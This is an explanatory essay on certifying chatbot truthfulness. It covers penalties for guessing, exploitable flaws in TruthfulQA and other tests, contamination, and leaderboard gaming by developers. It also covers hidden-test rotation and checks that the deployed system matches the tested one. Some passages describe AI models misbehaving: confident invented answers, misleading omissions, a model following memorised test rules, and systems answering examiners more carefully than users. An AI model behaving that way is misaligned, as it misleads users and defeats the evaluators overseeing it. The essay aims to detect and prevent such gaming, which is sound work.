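Most AI tests have the opposite fault and reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a school exam in which an unsure student should always write something. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of a point, which is better than the zero it gets for admitting it doesn't know. Of the ten widely used tests the paper examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth uses a graded scale, on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

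Developers tune their models to do well on such tests, and the researchers argue that this is why confident guessing survives the later stages of training, which often aim to remove it. They asked one leading model for Kalai's own birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

They propose to charge for wrong answers, and the right charge follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and declining scores 0. The expected score from answering is

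*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

This is above zero, and so better than declining, when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If the certifier wants the model to answer only when it is more than *t* confident, it should set *k*/(1 + *k*) equal to *t*. Solving for *k* gives

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 at 75 per cent (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), 9 at 90 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent.

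The rule deals well with the model that answered only the easiest fifth of the questions. At a threshold of 50 per cent, that model scores 198 − 2 = 196, less than half the 638 − 162 = 476 it would score by answering everything except the hardest group. Answering everything would score 396. At a threshold of 90 per cent, answering only the easiest group scores 180, while answering everything scores −2,020. Answering so few questions is therefore a fault in a pub quiz but good behaviour in a chatbot that gives out legal deadlines.

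The certifier still has to choose *t*. If a false answer about a deadline does 19 times as much harm as a true one does good, the penalty should be 19 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 95 per cent. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical for general tests because harm depends on the question, the product and its users. They would instead state a threshold in each question's instructions, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, so that every developer knows how answers will be scored. A certifier that tests one product for one use can estimate the harm more easily. It should tell the developer the threshold in advance but leave it out of the questions, since real users won't tell the chatbot how confident it needs to be.

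### What happened to TruthfulQA

The history of TruthfulQA, the best-known test with "truthful" in its name, shows what can go wrong even without a certificate at stake. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and politics, that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. The aim was to catch "imitative falsehoods", errors that a model learns by imitating human writing. The best model answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for humans. The largest models generally did worst, possibly because they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

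In the main version of TruthfulQA, models wrote their own answers, and graders judged whether these were informative as well as true. Many later researchers used the multiple-choice version, which was easier to mark. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), by the AI researcher Alex Turner, showed that a simple procedure could pick the right option without seeing the question. One question asked what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and two of the four options were smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Only one option can be right, and these two mean the same thing, so both must be wrong. Picking the odd one out also worked well, because several false options often resembled one another.

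In theory, the two tricks together reach 79.6 per cent, though Turner later said this might be slightly too high. His working version reached about 67 per cent. Random guessing gets 22 per cent, and GPT-4 scored 60 per cent when OpenAI released it.

The test's creators replied in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. They had deliberately written many near-identical answers to help graders recognise different wordings, but these answers became clues when listed together as options. They published a new version with one true and one false option per question. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old one, which the creators took as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options much. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model that guesses will be right half the time with two options but only roughly a fifth of the time with five or six.

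The repair did not remove all the clues. *Judging by the Cover*, published in September 2026, trained a simple classifier on six features of style, such as an answer's length and whether it opens with a negation. Without access to the questions, the classifier picked the true answer 68.9 per cent of the time on the two-option version, where chance is 50 per cent. A quarter of the true answers begin with a negation, against 6 per cent of the false ones. The researchers then removed the pairs with the strongest clues, leaving 476 of 790, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2 per cent. The cleaned test ranked 14 models in nearly the same order as the full one, so the clues may have done little to distort past comparisons, but a developer trying to win a certificate would have more reason to use them.

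Other multiple-choice tests share TruthfulQA's weakness. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often pick the right answer on popular tests without seeing the question. It recommends removing the options, letting the model write its own answer, and having another model compare that with a reference answer. A certifier that still prefers multiple choice should first give the options alone to a simple program, and fix the test if the program does much better than chance.

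TruthfulQA has also weakened with age. Bang and colleagues found that scores on it are saturated because its questions have entered models' training data (contamination). They also found that some of its reference answers are wrong, so a model could lose points for a correct answer. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, also cites earlier research that found evidence of contamination.

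Many people also use TruthfulQA as a test of hallucination, which Bang and colleagues consider a mistake. They define hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied, and factuality as agreement with the world. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, it is out of date but not hallucinating under this definition. A model that repeats a superstition it learned from the web isn't hallucinating either, but TruthfulQA was built to find that sort of error.

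A truthfulness certificate has to measure factuality, because some definitions of hallucination may not count outdated answers. Under such a definition, DeepSeek might not have hallucinated when it named Keir Starmer as prime minister two months after he had left office. A company could also honestly advertise a very low hallucination rate for a benefits chatbot that quotes every claimant last year's payment amounts.

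### How current tests treat silence and error

SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, two newer tests of factual knowledge, allow models to decline to answer. They use different scoring formulas, and the choice of formula can reverse a ranking of models.

SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned version of a 2024 OpenAI test. Some of the original's 4,326 questions had wrong reference answers, and many were repetitive, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. SimpleQA Verified's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For *N* questions, with *m* attempted and *c* correct, F1 simplifies to 2*c*/(*N* + *m*).

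An extra guess raises a model's F1 score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 per cent, so any guess with better than about a 14 per cent chance of being right would have raised its score. The model declined 64.5 per cent of the questions. Had it guessed at all of them and been right one time in five, its F1 would have risen to about 32 per cent, while its wrong answers would have gone from 16 to 68 in every 100 questions. F1 is a reasonable summary of what a model knows, but a certifier who used it would reward developers for models that guess, even when most of the guesses are wrong.

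*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 difficult questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The model is told to answer only if it is confident. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining or answering partly correctly scores 0. The overall score ranges from −100 to 100. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with *t* set at 50 per cent.

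At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Scores have since risen quickly. In Artificial Analysis' rankings, the leader had 33 points in spring 2026, and GPT-6 Astra led with 44 in September. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Gemini 4 Carbon leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, so a model that declined every question would no longer come near the top.

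The table uses published scores to estimate the number of wrong answers per 100 questions for two models on each test. The tests use different questions, so only models on the same test can be compared.

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified: Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 |
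| AA-Omniscience v1.1: Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1: Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6 | 4.6 | 36.8 | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, but gives nearly five times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Which one is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. With a penalty of 9, under which a model should answer only if it is more than 90 per cent confident, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 17 and Claude Fable 5.1 would score −130. The real gap might be smaller, because both models took the test under a penalty of 1 and would probably decline more often if told to answer only when 90 per cent confident.

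Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent, while a model with one wrong answer and 99 refusals has a rate of 1 per cent. In September 2026 the lowest rate, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that ranked far below the top models for accuracy. A buyer who saw that figure on a certificate could think it the most reliable system on the market.

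Neither test could serve as a certifier's main test for a product like the benefits chatbot. Both ask models to answer from memory, and Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results on theirs when models can use tools such as web search. Both also ask for short answers, such as a name or a date, while chatbots mostly write long ones. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the original SimpleQA, leaves open whether models that give better short answers also make fewer errors in long ones.

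### Figures to report together

Each of these scores can improve while something it doesn't measure gets worse, so a certifier should publish several. Four would be enough for the benefits chatbot, which gave 25 false answers to 5,000 questions.

The main score is the number of falsehoods per question asked. To count falsehoods in long answers, Evans and colleagues suggest having one process list the claims an answer makes and another judge whether each is true, which makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. If the 25 false answers contained 31 false claims, the score would be 0.6 per 100 questions.

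The share of questions declined should appear next to this figure, split by whether the question had an answer. Roig found that models which are good at finding facts in documents may still invent facts that aren't there, so a test needs some questions with no answer, such as one about a benefit that doesn't exist. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 questions were of this kind, and the chatbot correctly declined 492 of them and invented an answer to the other 8. Suppose it also declined 400 of the 4,500 questions that did have an answer, which shows how often its caution leaves users without an answer they could have had. If a developer trained it to refuse more, the falsehood figure would fall, but the published share of answerable questions declined would rise. The certifier could also set a maximum for that share.

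To show severity, the certifier could report how many falsehoods concerned amounts, deadlines or eligibility, and describe the worst one. Evans and colleagues would also search for the worst cases. They doubt that any system could avoid negligent falsehoods on every possible input, and suggest the more modest requirement that it never lie to defend an earlier mistake. To test for this, the certifier would ask follow-up questions after each false answer and record whether the chatbot corrected itself.

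Few people want a chatbot that gives a percentage with every sentence, so the certifier could instead measure calibration by comparing the error rates of answers with and without a hedge. Suppose the chatbot hedged 200 of its answers and 12 of those were false, while 13 of the other 3,908 were false. Then 6 per cent of the hedged answers were wrong, against 0.3 per cent of the rest, and a claimant who sees "probably" has good reason to check. If the developer made the chatbot hedge every answer, the certifier would have no difference to report.

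### True statements that mislead

A system can do well on all four figures and still mislead people. Suppose a claimant asks the benefits chatbot whether she can take a part-time job, and it replies that many people on her benefit work part-time. The reply is true, relevant and confidently stated, but if it leaves out that her payments will fall as her earnings rise, she may take a job that leaves her with much less money than she expected. The certifier would record no falsehood, no refusal and no calibration error. A company that profits from such omissions has a reason to make more of them as the falsehood count becomes stricter. The critic of the 2021 proposal warned about this "displaced harm".

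The certifier can catch some of this by listing, before the test, the facts a fair answer to each question must include, and then counting the answers that leave any out. A developer could respond by having the chatbot recite every rule it knows, which would bury the important fact in a long answer. The list also can't cover slant that comes from emphasis or tone.

A more direct method is to let volunteers put their questions to the chatbot and then ask them what they now believe. If many of them think their payments won't change, the answer has misled them, even if no sentence in it was false. This is slow and expensive, so a certifier could probably afford it for only a few dozen questions, which should be the ones where a wrong belief would do the most harm.

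## Keeping the test hidden and replacing its questions

All of these measures work only if the chatbot hasn't seen the questions before. If it has, it can answer them correctly for the certifier and still misinform everyone else. A certifier therefore needs a hidden test, whose questions the developer doesn't see before or after testing. But secrecy alone is not enough, because developers can tune a system even to questions they haven't seen.

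### How questions get out

Test questions most often reach a model through its training data, which researchers call contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes. Programs that collect web pages for training may pick up the test's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its questions. Collections of example conversations may contain similar questions, and some developers add test questions on purpose. Paraphrased and translated questions are also contamination, so a search for exact copies will miss some leaks. Roig cites research in which a fairly small model matched GPT-4's scores after training on reworded test questions. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

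Contamination sometimes shows in what a model writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four "base" models, which are language models that developers haven't yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each one some solved examples and a question from a public test, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, and in one case reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in one programming test and 85 per cent of the questions in a science quiz. A DeepSeek model reproduced 9 per cent of the programming problems and none of the science questions.

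The researchers then recalculated the scores, marking every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This drop probably overstates how much ERNIE gained from having seen the questions, since it could have answered some of them correctly anyway. But the researchers counted only complete, near-exact copies, so they would have missed any reworded ones.

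*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that contamination affects models unequally and that inflated scores need not change their order. That is some comfort to a buyer who only wants the best of several models. A certificate states a rate, and contamination lowers the measured rate directly. If the true falsehood rate is *f*, and the model has memorised the right answers to a share *s* of the questions, the test will measure about

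*f* × (1 − *s*).

A chatbot that gives false answers to 8 per cent of questions would, on average, meet a 5 per cent limit once it had memorised the correct answers to 37.5 per cent of the test.

Those tests were public, and hiding the questions closes most of these routes, but not the one through the developer's own computers. To test a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, the certifier has to send the questions there, and the servers can record them. So the certifier can count on the questions being secret only until it first uses them.

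Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, shows how much a developer can collect this way. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine the models' scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that developers who run their own models receive every prompt the site sends to those models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, and they used its models for experiments. Cohere received 5.9 per cent of the prompts with one model on the site and 19.4 per cent with three.

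Old prompts are useful because people repeat themselves. About 7 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. To measure what a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with 0, 30 and 70 per cent of the training examples taken from the Arena. They compared each copy's answers to 500 Arena-style prompts with a rival model's. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5 per cent of the comparisons, and the copy with the most won 49.9 per cent. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the same two copies scored 66.5 and 65.9 per cent, so the Arena data had made the model better at Arena prompts but not more knowledgeable.

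LMArena, the company behind the site, objected that this experiment did not show what would happen on the Arena itself, because it used a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. The objection is fair, but a fixed set of questions with an automatic marker is close to what a certifier would use.

Training a benefits chatbot on thousands of realistic questions similar to the test's will probably improve its answers to real claimants as well as its test score. This training misleads the certifier only where the test differs from real use, for example if the test has no questions about appeals and the developer stops working on them.

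### Passing by trying again

A developer can also pass without learning anything about the questions. Suppose the certifier asks 1,000 questions and allows at most 50 false answers, a limit of 5 per cent. A chatbot with a true falsehood rate of 5.5 per cent should fail. It will give 55 false answers on average, but the number varies from test to test with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.055 × 0.945), or about 7. It therefore has about a 27 per cent chance of giving 50 or fewer. If the developer can try ten times, and each attempt is independent, the chance of passing at least once is

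1 − (1 − 0.27)¹⁰,

which is more than 95 per cent.

Attempts at the test are independent only if the certifier draws fresh questions each time. With the same questions, an unchanged chatbot would give much the same answers and get much the same score. Fresh questions prevent the developer from learning the test, but they also give an unchanged chatbot another chance to pass by luck on every attempt.

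If the certifier reuses the questions, a developer can make a small change to the chatbot, submit it, keep the change if the score improves and try again. After enough rounds, the chatbot does better on those 1,000 questions than on similar ones, even though the developer has never read any of them. The certifier can slow this down by reporting only a pass or a fail and not revealing which questions the chatbot got wrong.

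Singh and colleagues found that developers were making many attempts on Chatbot Arena. Before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025, Meta tested 27 versions there under anonymous names. Developers could see how each version did and choose which to release. To find out how much this helps, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

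LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who can pick the better of two noisy scores gains from the noise. The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues reported their simulation's results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena said that the variation in the simulation was an arbitrary choice, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Where four models are within 17 points of each other, 11 points would be worth two or three places.

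LMArena also argued that the advantage disappears as new votes come in after release. Under its *Leaderboard Policy*, last updated in September 2025, LMArena still lets developers test several versions privately, but marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. A certifier could similarly let a developer practise, then base the result only on one confirmation test with fresh questions.

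The table compares this rule with others for a chatbot that should fail (its actual falsehood rate is 5.5 per cent) and one that should pass (4.5 per cent). Every attempt uses fresh questions.

| Rule | Chance that the 5.5% chatbot passes | Chance that the 4.5% chatbot passes |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, 1,000 questions, at most 50 false | 27% | 80% |
| Ten attempts, same test | 96% | nearly 100% |
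| Ten attempts, at most 40 false | 17% | 94% |
| Ten attempts, 5,000 questions, at most 250 false | 48% | nearly 100% |
| Ten attempts, then one confirmation test of 1,000 questions | 26% | 80% |
| One attempt, 5,000 questions, at most 250 false | 6% | 96% |

A single long test does best. A stricter limit also looks good in the table, but only because the figures are based on every developer making ten attempts. Under that limit, an honest developer who tried once with the 4.5 per cent chatbot would have only a one-in-four chance of passing.

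A developer whose chatbot fails should get another chance after making real improvements. The certifier could allow, say, two attempts a year and print the number of attempts on the certificate, so that a buyer can tell a first-time pass from a pass on the sixth try. Singh and colleagues similarly recommended that Chatbot Arena set a public limit on private versions and not allow scores to be withdrawn. These rules won't stop a developer from taking the same chatbot to several certifiers until one passes it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and certifiers could also share their records of failures.

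### Sending in a special version

Even a long hidden test with one attempt proves little if the developer submits a system that customers will never use. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it heavily promoted the Chatbot Arena result of one of its models, Maverick. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. The standard version ranked 32nd. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters.

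Scores on the site are often close together, so a drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality. Still, anyone who chose Maverick for its second place got a different model from the one that earned it. Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun has said that he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have known this firsthand.

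Makers of building products have done similar things where lives were at stake. A fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, describes how two manufacturers came to sell insulation for tall buildings. The relevant British test sets fire to a full-size mock-up of an outside wall, and the result applies only to the combination of materials tested.

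Celotex made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower. A mock-up containing its product failed the fire test in early 2014. For a second test that May, the mock-up also contained fire-resistant boards, placed at critical points so that it would pass. The test report did not mention the boards, and Celotex marketed the insulation as suitable for buildings over 18 metres tall. The inquiry found that the laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, was complicit.

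Kingspan, whose insulation was also on the tower in small amounts, relied on an outdated test. A wall containing its product passed in 2005. The company then changed the product, and walls containing the new version did disastrously in later tests, but Kingspan kept using the 2005 result to sell it and withdrew the result only in 2020. It also presented a pass for one wall design as proof that the insulation was safe in others.

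A chatbot company could copy Celotex by switching on an extra filter for the test, or by secretly having staff check the answers before the certifier sees them. It could copy Kingspan by advertising this year's model with last year's certificate. A company could also buy a certified chatbot's language model, connect it to different documents and claim the same falsehood rate, which would repeat the mistake of treating a result for a whole wall as a property of one material.

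A certifier can make it harder for a developer to get a special version of its chatbot certified by testing through an ordinary customer account, without saying which account it is. If it has to test before release, it can later put a random sample of the same questions to the public version and compare the falsehood rates. It should also list every part of the system it tested, so that a missing filter is easy to notice.

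### Who owns the questions

Secrecy also depends on who pays for the test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 per cent on it, far above earlier models. OpenAI's funding of the test then became public. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and receives all of them, but Epoch AI withholds the solutions to 50.

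The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes a post saying that most of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems had believed only Epoch AI would use them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the institute should have pushed harder to be open about the arrangement. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. A reader commenting on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that raised the matter, advised Epoch AI to get that agreement in writing. OpenAI staff denied using the problems to guide o3's development in any way.

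Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise, but outsiders had no way to check. The promise also covered only training. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* points out that a company can gain a good deal from problems it never trains on, for example by using them to compare training methods. Epoch AI mentioned the held-back set as a safeguard in its first replies, but the project's leader then explained that the institute was still developing it, so it could not have protected the December result.

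A set of 50 problems is also small, so a score of 25 per cent has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If a model scored 25 per cent on the 250 problems whose solutions its developer had seen and 15 per cent on the 50 it hadn't, the gap would be only about 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence that access to the solutions had helped. Fifty questions would reveal almost nothing about the low falsehood rates that matter for a truthfulness certificate.

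A certifier should own its questions, pay for them from a general fund or from fees that give no developer any rights over them, and publish a list of who has seen them. It is still worth having a developer's written promise not to use the questions to train its system or to choose between versions of it.

### Rotating the questions

Some questions will leak however careful the certifier is, and test rotation limits how long a leak stays useful. Suppose the certifier writes a bank of 12,000 questions about benefits before the scheme opens. It uses 4,000 in the first round and then retires half of them. The second round combines the other 2,000 with 2,000 unused questions. After each later round, the certifier retires the questions it has used twice. It should also retire any question that it prints on a certificate as an example of a known failure.

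Using every question only once would be safer still, but carrying some over lets the certifier compare rounds. If a chatbot tested in September has a higher falsehood rate than one tested in March, the September questions may have been harder. Both chatbots answered the carried-over questions, so the certifier can compare them on those. Examination boards compare different years' papers in a similar way.

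The new questions also serve as a check on the old ones. Suppose that in September the benefits chatbot gives false answers to 2 per cent of the 2,000 old questions and 5 per cent of the 2,000 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.02 × 0.98/2,000 + 0.05 × 0.95/2,000) ≈ 0.0058,

or 0.58 percentage points. The gap of 3 points is about five standard errors, so chance alone would almost never produce it. With only 200 new questions, the same gap would be about 1.9 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about 6 per cent of the time.

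A gap that isn't due to chance may still have an innocent cause. The new questions may be harder because the writers used the obvious ideas first, or because they ask about rules that changed last month, which any chatbot is more likely to get wrong. The certifier can prevent the first problem by writing the whole bank in advance and choosing at random which questions to use in each round, so that old and new questions are about equally hard. This doesn't solve the second problem, because the certifier can't write questions in advance about rules that don't exist yet.

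For those, the certifier needs a reference system that can't have learned the old questions, such as a freely downloadable model that it runs on its own machines and whose training ended before anyone wrote the questions. Suppose this model's falsehood rate is 4 per cent on the old questions and 9 per cent on the new ones. The new questions are then probably harder, and the chatbot's gap is no cause for suspicion. If the reference model's rate barely moves, from 4 to 4.2 per cent, the chatbot has probably learned some of the old questions. Its gap is then 2.8 points larger than the reference model's, or about 3.3 standard errors.

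The certifier can also change old questions slightly so that the right answer changes, for example by raising the claimant's savings above the limit for a benefit. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a test of this kind, in which two AI models attempted 89 programming tasks and then altered versions of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. The researchers conclude that the models may be overfitted to the original tasks. However, they did not test a model known to be unfamiliar with those tasks, so the scores may have fallen partly because the altered tasks were harder.

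The kinds of errors a model makes can show whether it has memorised a test better than the size of the drop in its score. The same paper describes an earlier study of Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. In 23 per cent of its attempts, the model stated marking rules that weren't in its instructions as if they were. The previous version never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the newer model kept following the old rule. A harder task would produce varied mistakes, but a chatbot that repeats the old answer after the claimant's savings have changed has probably memorised it.

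If the evidence points to a leak, the certificate should give the rate on new questions, 5 per cent in this example, rather than an average of the two rates. The certifier should also retire every old question that the developer's servers have received. It doesn't need to accuse anyone of cheating, because the questions may have reached the training data by accident.

### What existing schemes do

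According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many AI tests combine a public set of questions for quick experiments with a private set, and their makers often update the questions. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language skills and translation, keeps all its live questions private and releases only examples. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) mentions a stronger arrangement, in which a trusted third party holds the questions and runs the evaluation. If that party also ran the chatbot on its own machines, the questions would never reach the developer's servers, but the developer would have to hand over the chatbot.

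The largest hidden test that resembles a certification scheme is AILuminate, which measures safety. MLCommons, an industry consortium, launched it in December 2024 to assess how often chatbots respond badly to prompts about twelve kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. AILuminate has 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 hidden prompts for the official test. Each system gets one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent".

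Two features of AILuminate would suit a truthfulness certificate. First, it has separate practice and official prompts, so a developer can find weaknesses without learning the official ones. A large gap between a system's practice and official results suggests that the developer tuned it to the practice set. Second, most of the grades depend on how the system compares with reference models. If MLCommons switched to harder prompts, the reference models would do worse too, so the grades should shift less than a plain percentage would. However, when a chatbot runs on its developer's servers, the hidden prompts still reach the developer, so AILuminate has to rely partly on rules and trust.

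In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, that sets out how providers should test their services before offering them to the public. Providers should have a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it at least once a month. In an assessment, testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. A national standard that builds on the document took effect in November 2025.

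These rules mainly test content control. The bank has to cover 31 risks, many of them about political content, discrimination or infringement of people's rights, and only a few about accuracy. The provider also builds the bank itself, so it knows the questions. Frequent updates keep the questions current, but the provider can still tune its system to them.

The Chinese scheme's limit on unnecessary refusals would be a good model for a truthfulness certifier's own cap. The scheme requires the provider to have a second bank of at least 500 questions that the system should refuse and a third of at least 500 that it shouldn't. The system must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in the second bank and no more than 5 per cent of those in the third.

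### The costs of secrecy

Public and hidden tests both contain mistakes, but outsiders can't find the ones in hidden tests. Researchers could repair TruthfulQA's flawed multiple-choice questions only because anyone could read them. FrontierMath's problems, most of them private, went uncorrected for much longer. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a revised version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

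Errors in the answer key matter more as the falsehood rate falls. If 1 per cent of the certifier's reference answers are wrong, a chatbot that answers every question correctly will appear to answer 1 per cent of them falsely, twice the rate on the benefits certificate. A contaminated model that has memorised the wrong reference answers could even score better than a more accurate one.

The certifier can reduce this problem while keeping the live questions secret. It can publish retired questions with the reference answers and the chatbot's replies, so that outsiders can estimate how often the marking is wrong. If they find marking errors in 20 of 2,000 retired questions, the live ones probably have a similar error rate. The developer can also contest particular marks before a result becomes final, although the certifier would have to show the developer those questions and then retire them.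 A small panel of outside experts, bound to secrecy, could check a random sample of the rest.

Writing fresh questions also takes a lot of work. In the rotation scheme above, the certifier needs 2,000 new questions per round. If writing one and checking its answer against the law takes half an hour, a round takes 1,000 hours, or more than six months of one person's full-time work. The initial bank of 12,000 would take about three and a half years. If the certifier tested every three months, it would run out of questions after a year. A narrow subject such as benefits may also run out of sensible questions, so that new ones either repeat old ones or are too obscure to matter to claimants.

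Roig has developed a way to produce fresh questions with less work. His program fills a database with invented facts, such as the rent and dates in a set of leases, then generates documents from those facts and questions about the documents. The answers are already in the database, so nobody has to write an answer key, and a new random seed produces a new set that no model can have memorised. For the benefits chatbot, a certifier could invent a benefit with its own rates and deadlines, add a leaflet about it to a test copy of the system's documents, and ask the chatbot about it.

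Roig works for a company that sells AI systems to businesses, and he claims only that a system that fails on such documents will fail on real ones. One that passes could still do badly in practice, because real leaflets are messier and real claimants ask vaguer questions. Generated questions also can't show whether the chatbot's own documents are up to date. They could replace a good part of the hidden test, but the certifier would still have to write the questions about current law by hand.

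## Checking that the system behaves the same when it is not being tested

Even fresh, secret questions show only how one system answered one examiner. A claimant can rely on the certificate only if the chatbot on the council's website is the one the certifier tested, and if it answers her as it answered the certifier. A company may swap in a cheaper model after the test. Even if it changes nothing, the same software may answer claimants less carefully than it answered the certifier.

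### Matching the deployed system to the tested one

The strongest remedy Evans and colleagues suggest for a swapped system is to run the chatbot on a trusted third party's hardware, so that the third party can check the code. The third party could compute a fingerprint of the files, a short string that changes if a single character changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the version that passed. For the benefits chatbot, the fingerprint would have to cover the instructions, filters and stored benefit rules as well as the language model. Each time the company corrected a payment rate, the fingerprint would change, so somebody would have to approve the correction. The company would also have to let an outsider run its most valuable software, and users would have to trust that outsider.

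Occasional audits with heavy penalties are cheaper. Suppose a company could save £120,000 a year by quietly running a cheaper model, and the certifier's audits have a 30 per cent chance of catching it within the year. The swap is unprofitable only if discovery costs the company more than £400,000 (£120,000/0.3). Losing the certificate might cost a large supplier that much, but a firm with two small council contracts has less to lose. If the certifier audits often enough to double the chance of discovery, any loss above £200,000 makes the swap unprofitable.

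Evans and colleagues also suggest that a company's AI systems could sign their statements with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone could then use a published key to confirm that a statement came from that company, even if it reached them as a copied message or through a robot. But the signature doesn't identify which software made the statement, so an uncertified model with access to the secret key would produce equally valid signatures.

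A certifier that relies on these methods must still take much on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Until they are, a truthfulness certificate should state that it relies partly on the company's word that the deployed system matches the tested one.

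### The Volkswagen diesels

Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the laboratory and on the road while running the same software, so even confirming that the cars on sale were identical to the tested ones would not have exposed the company.

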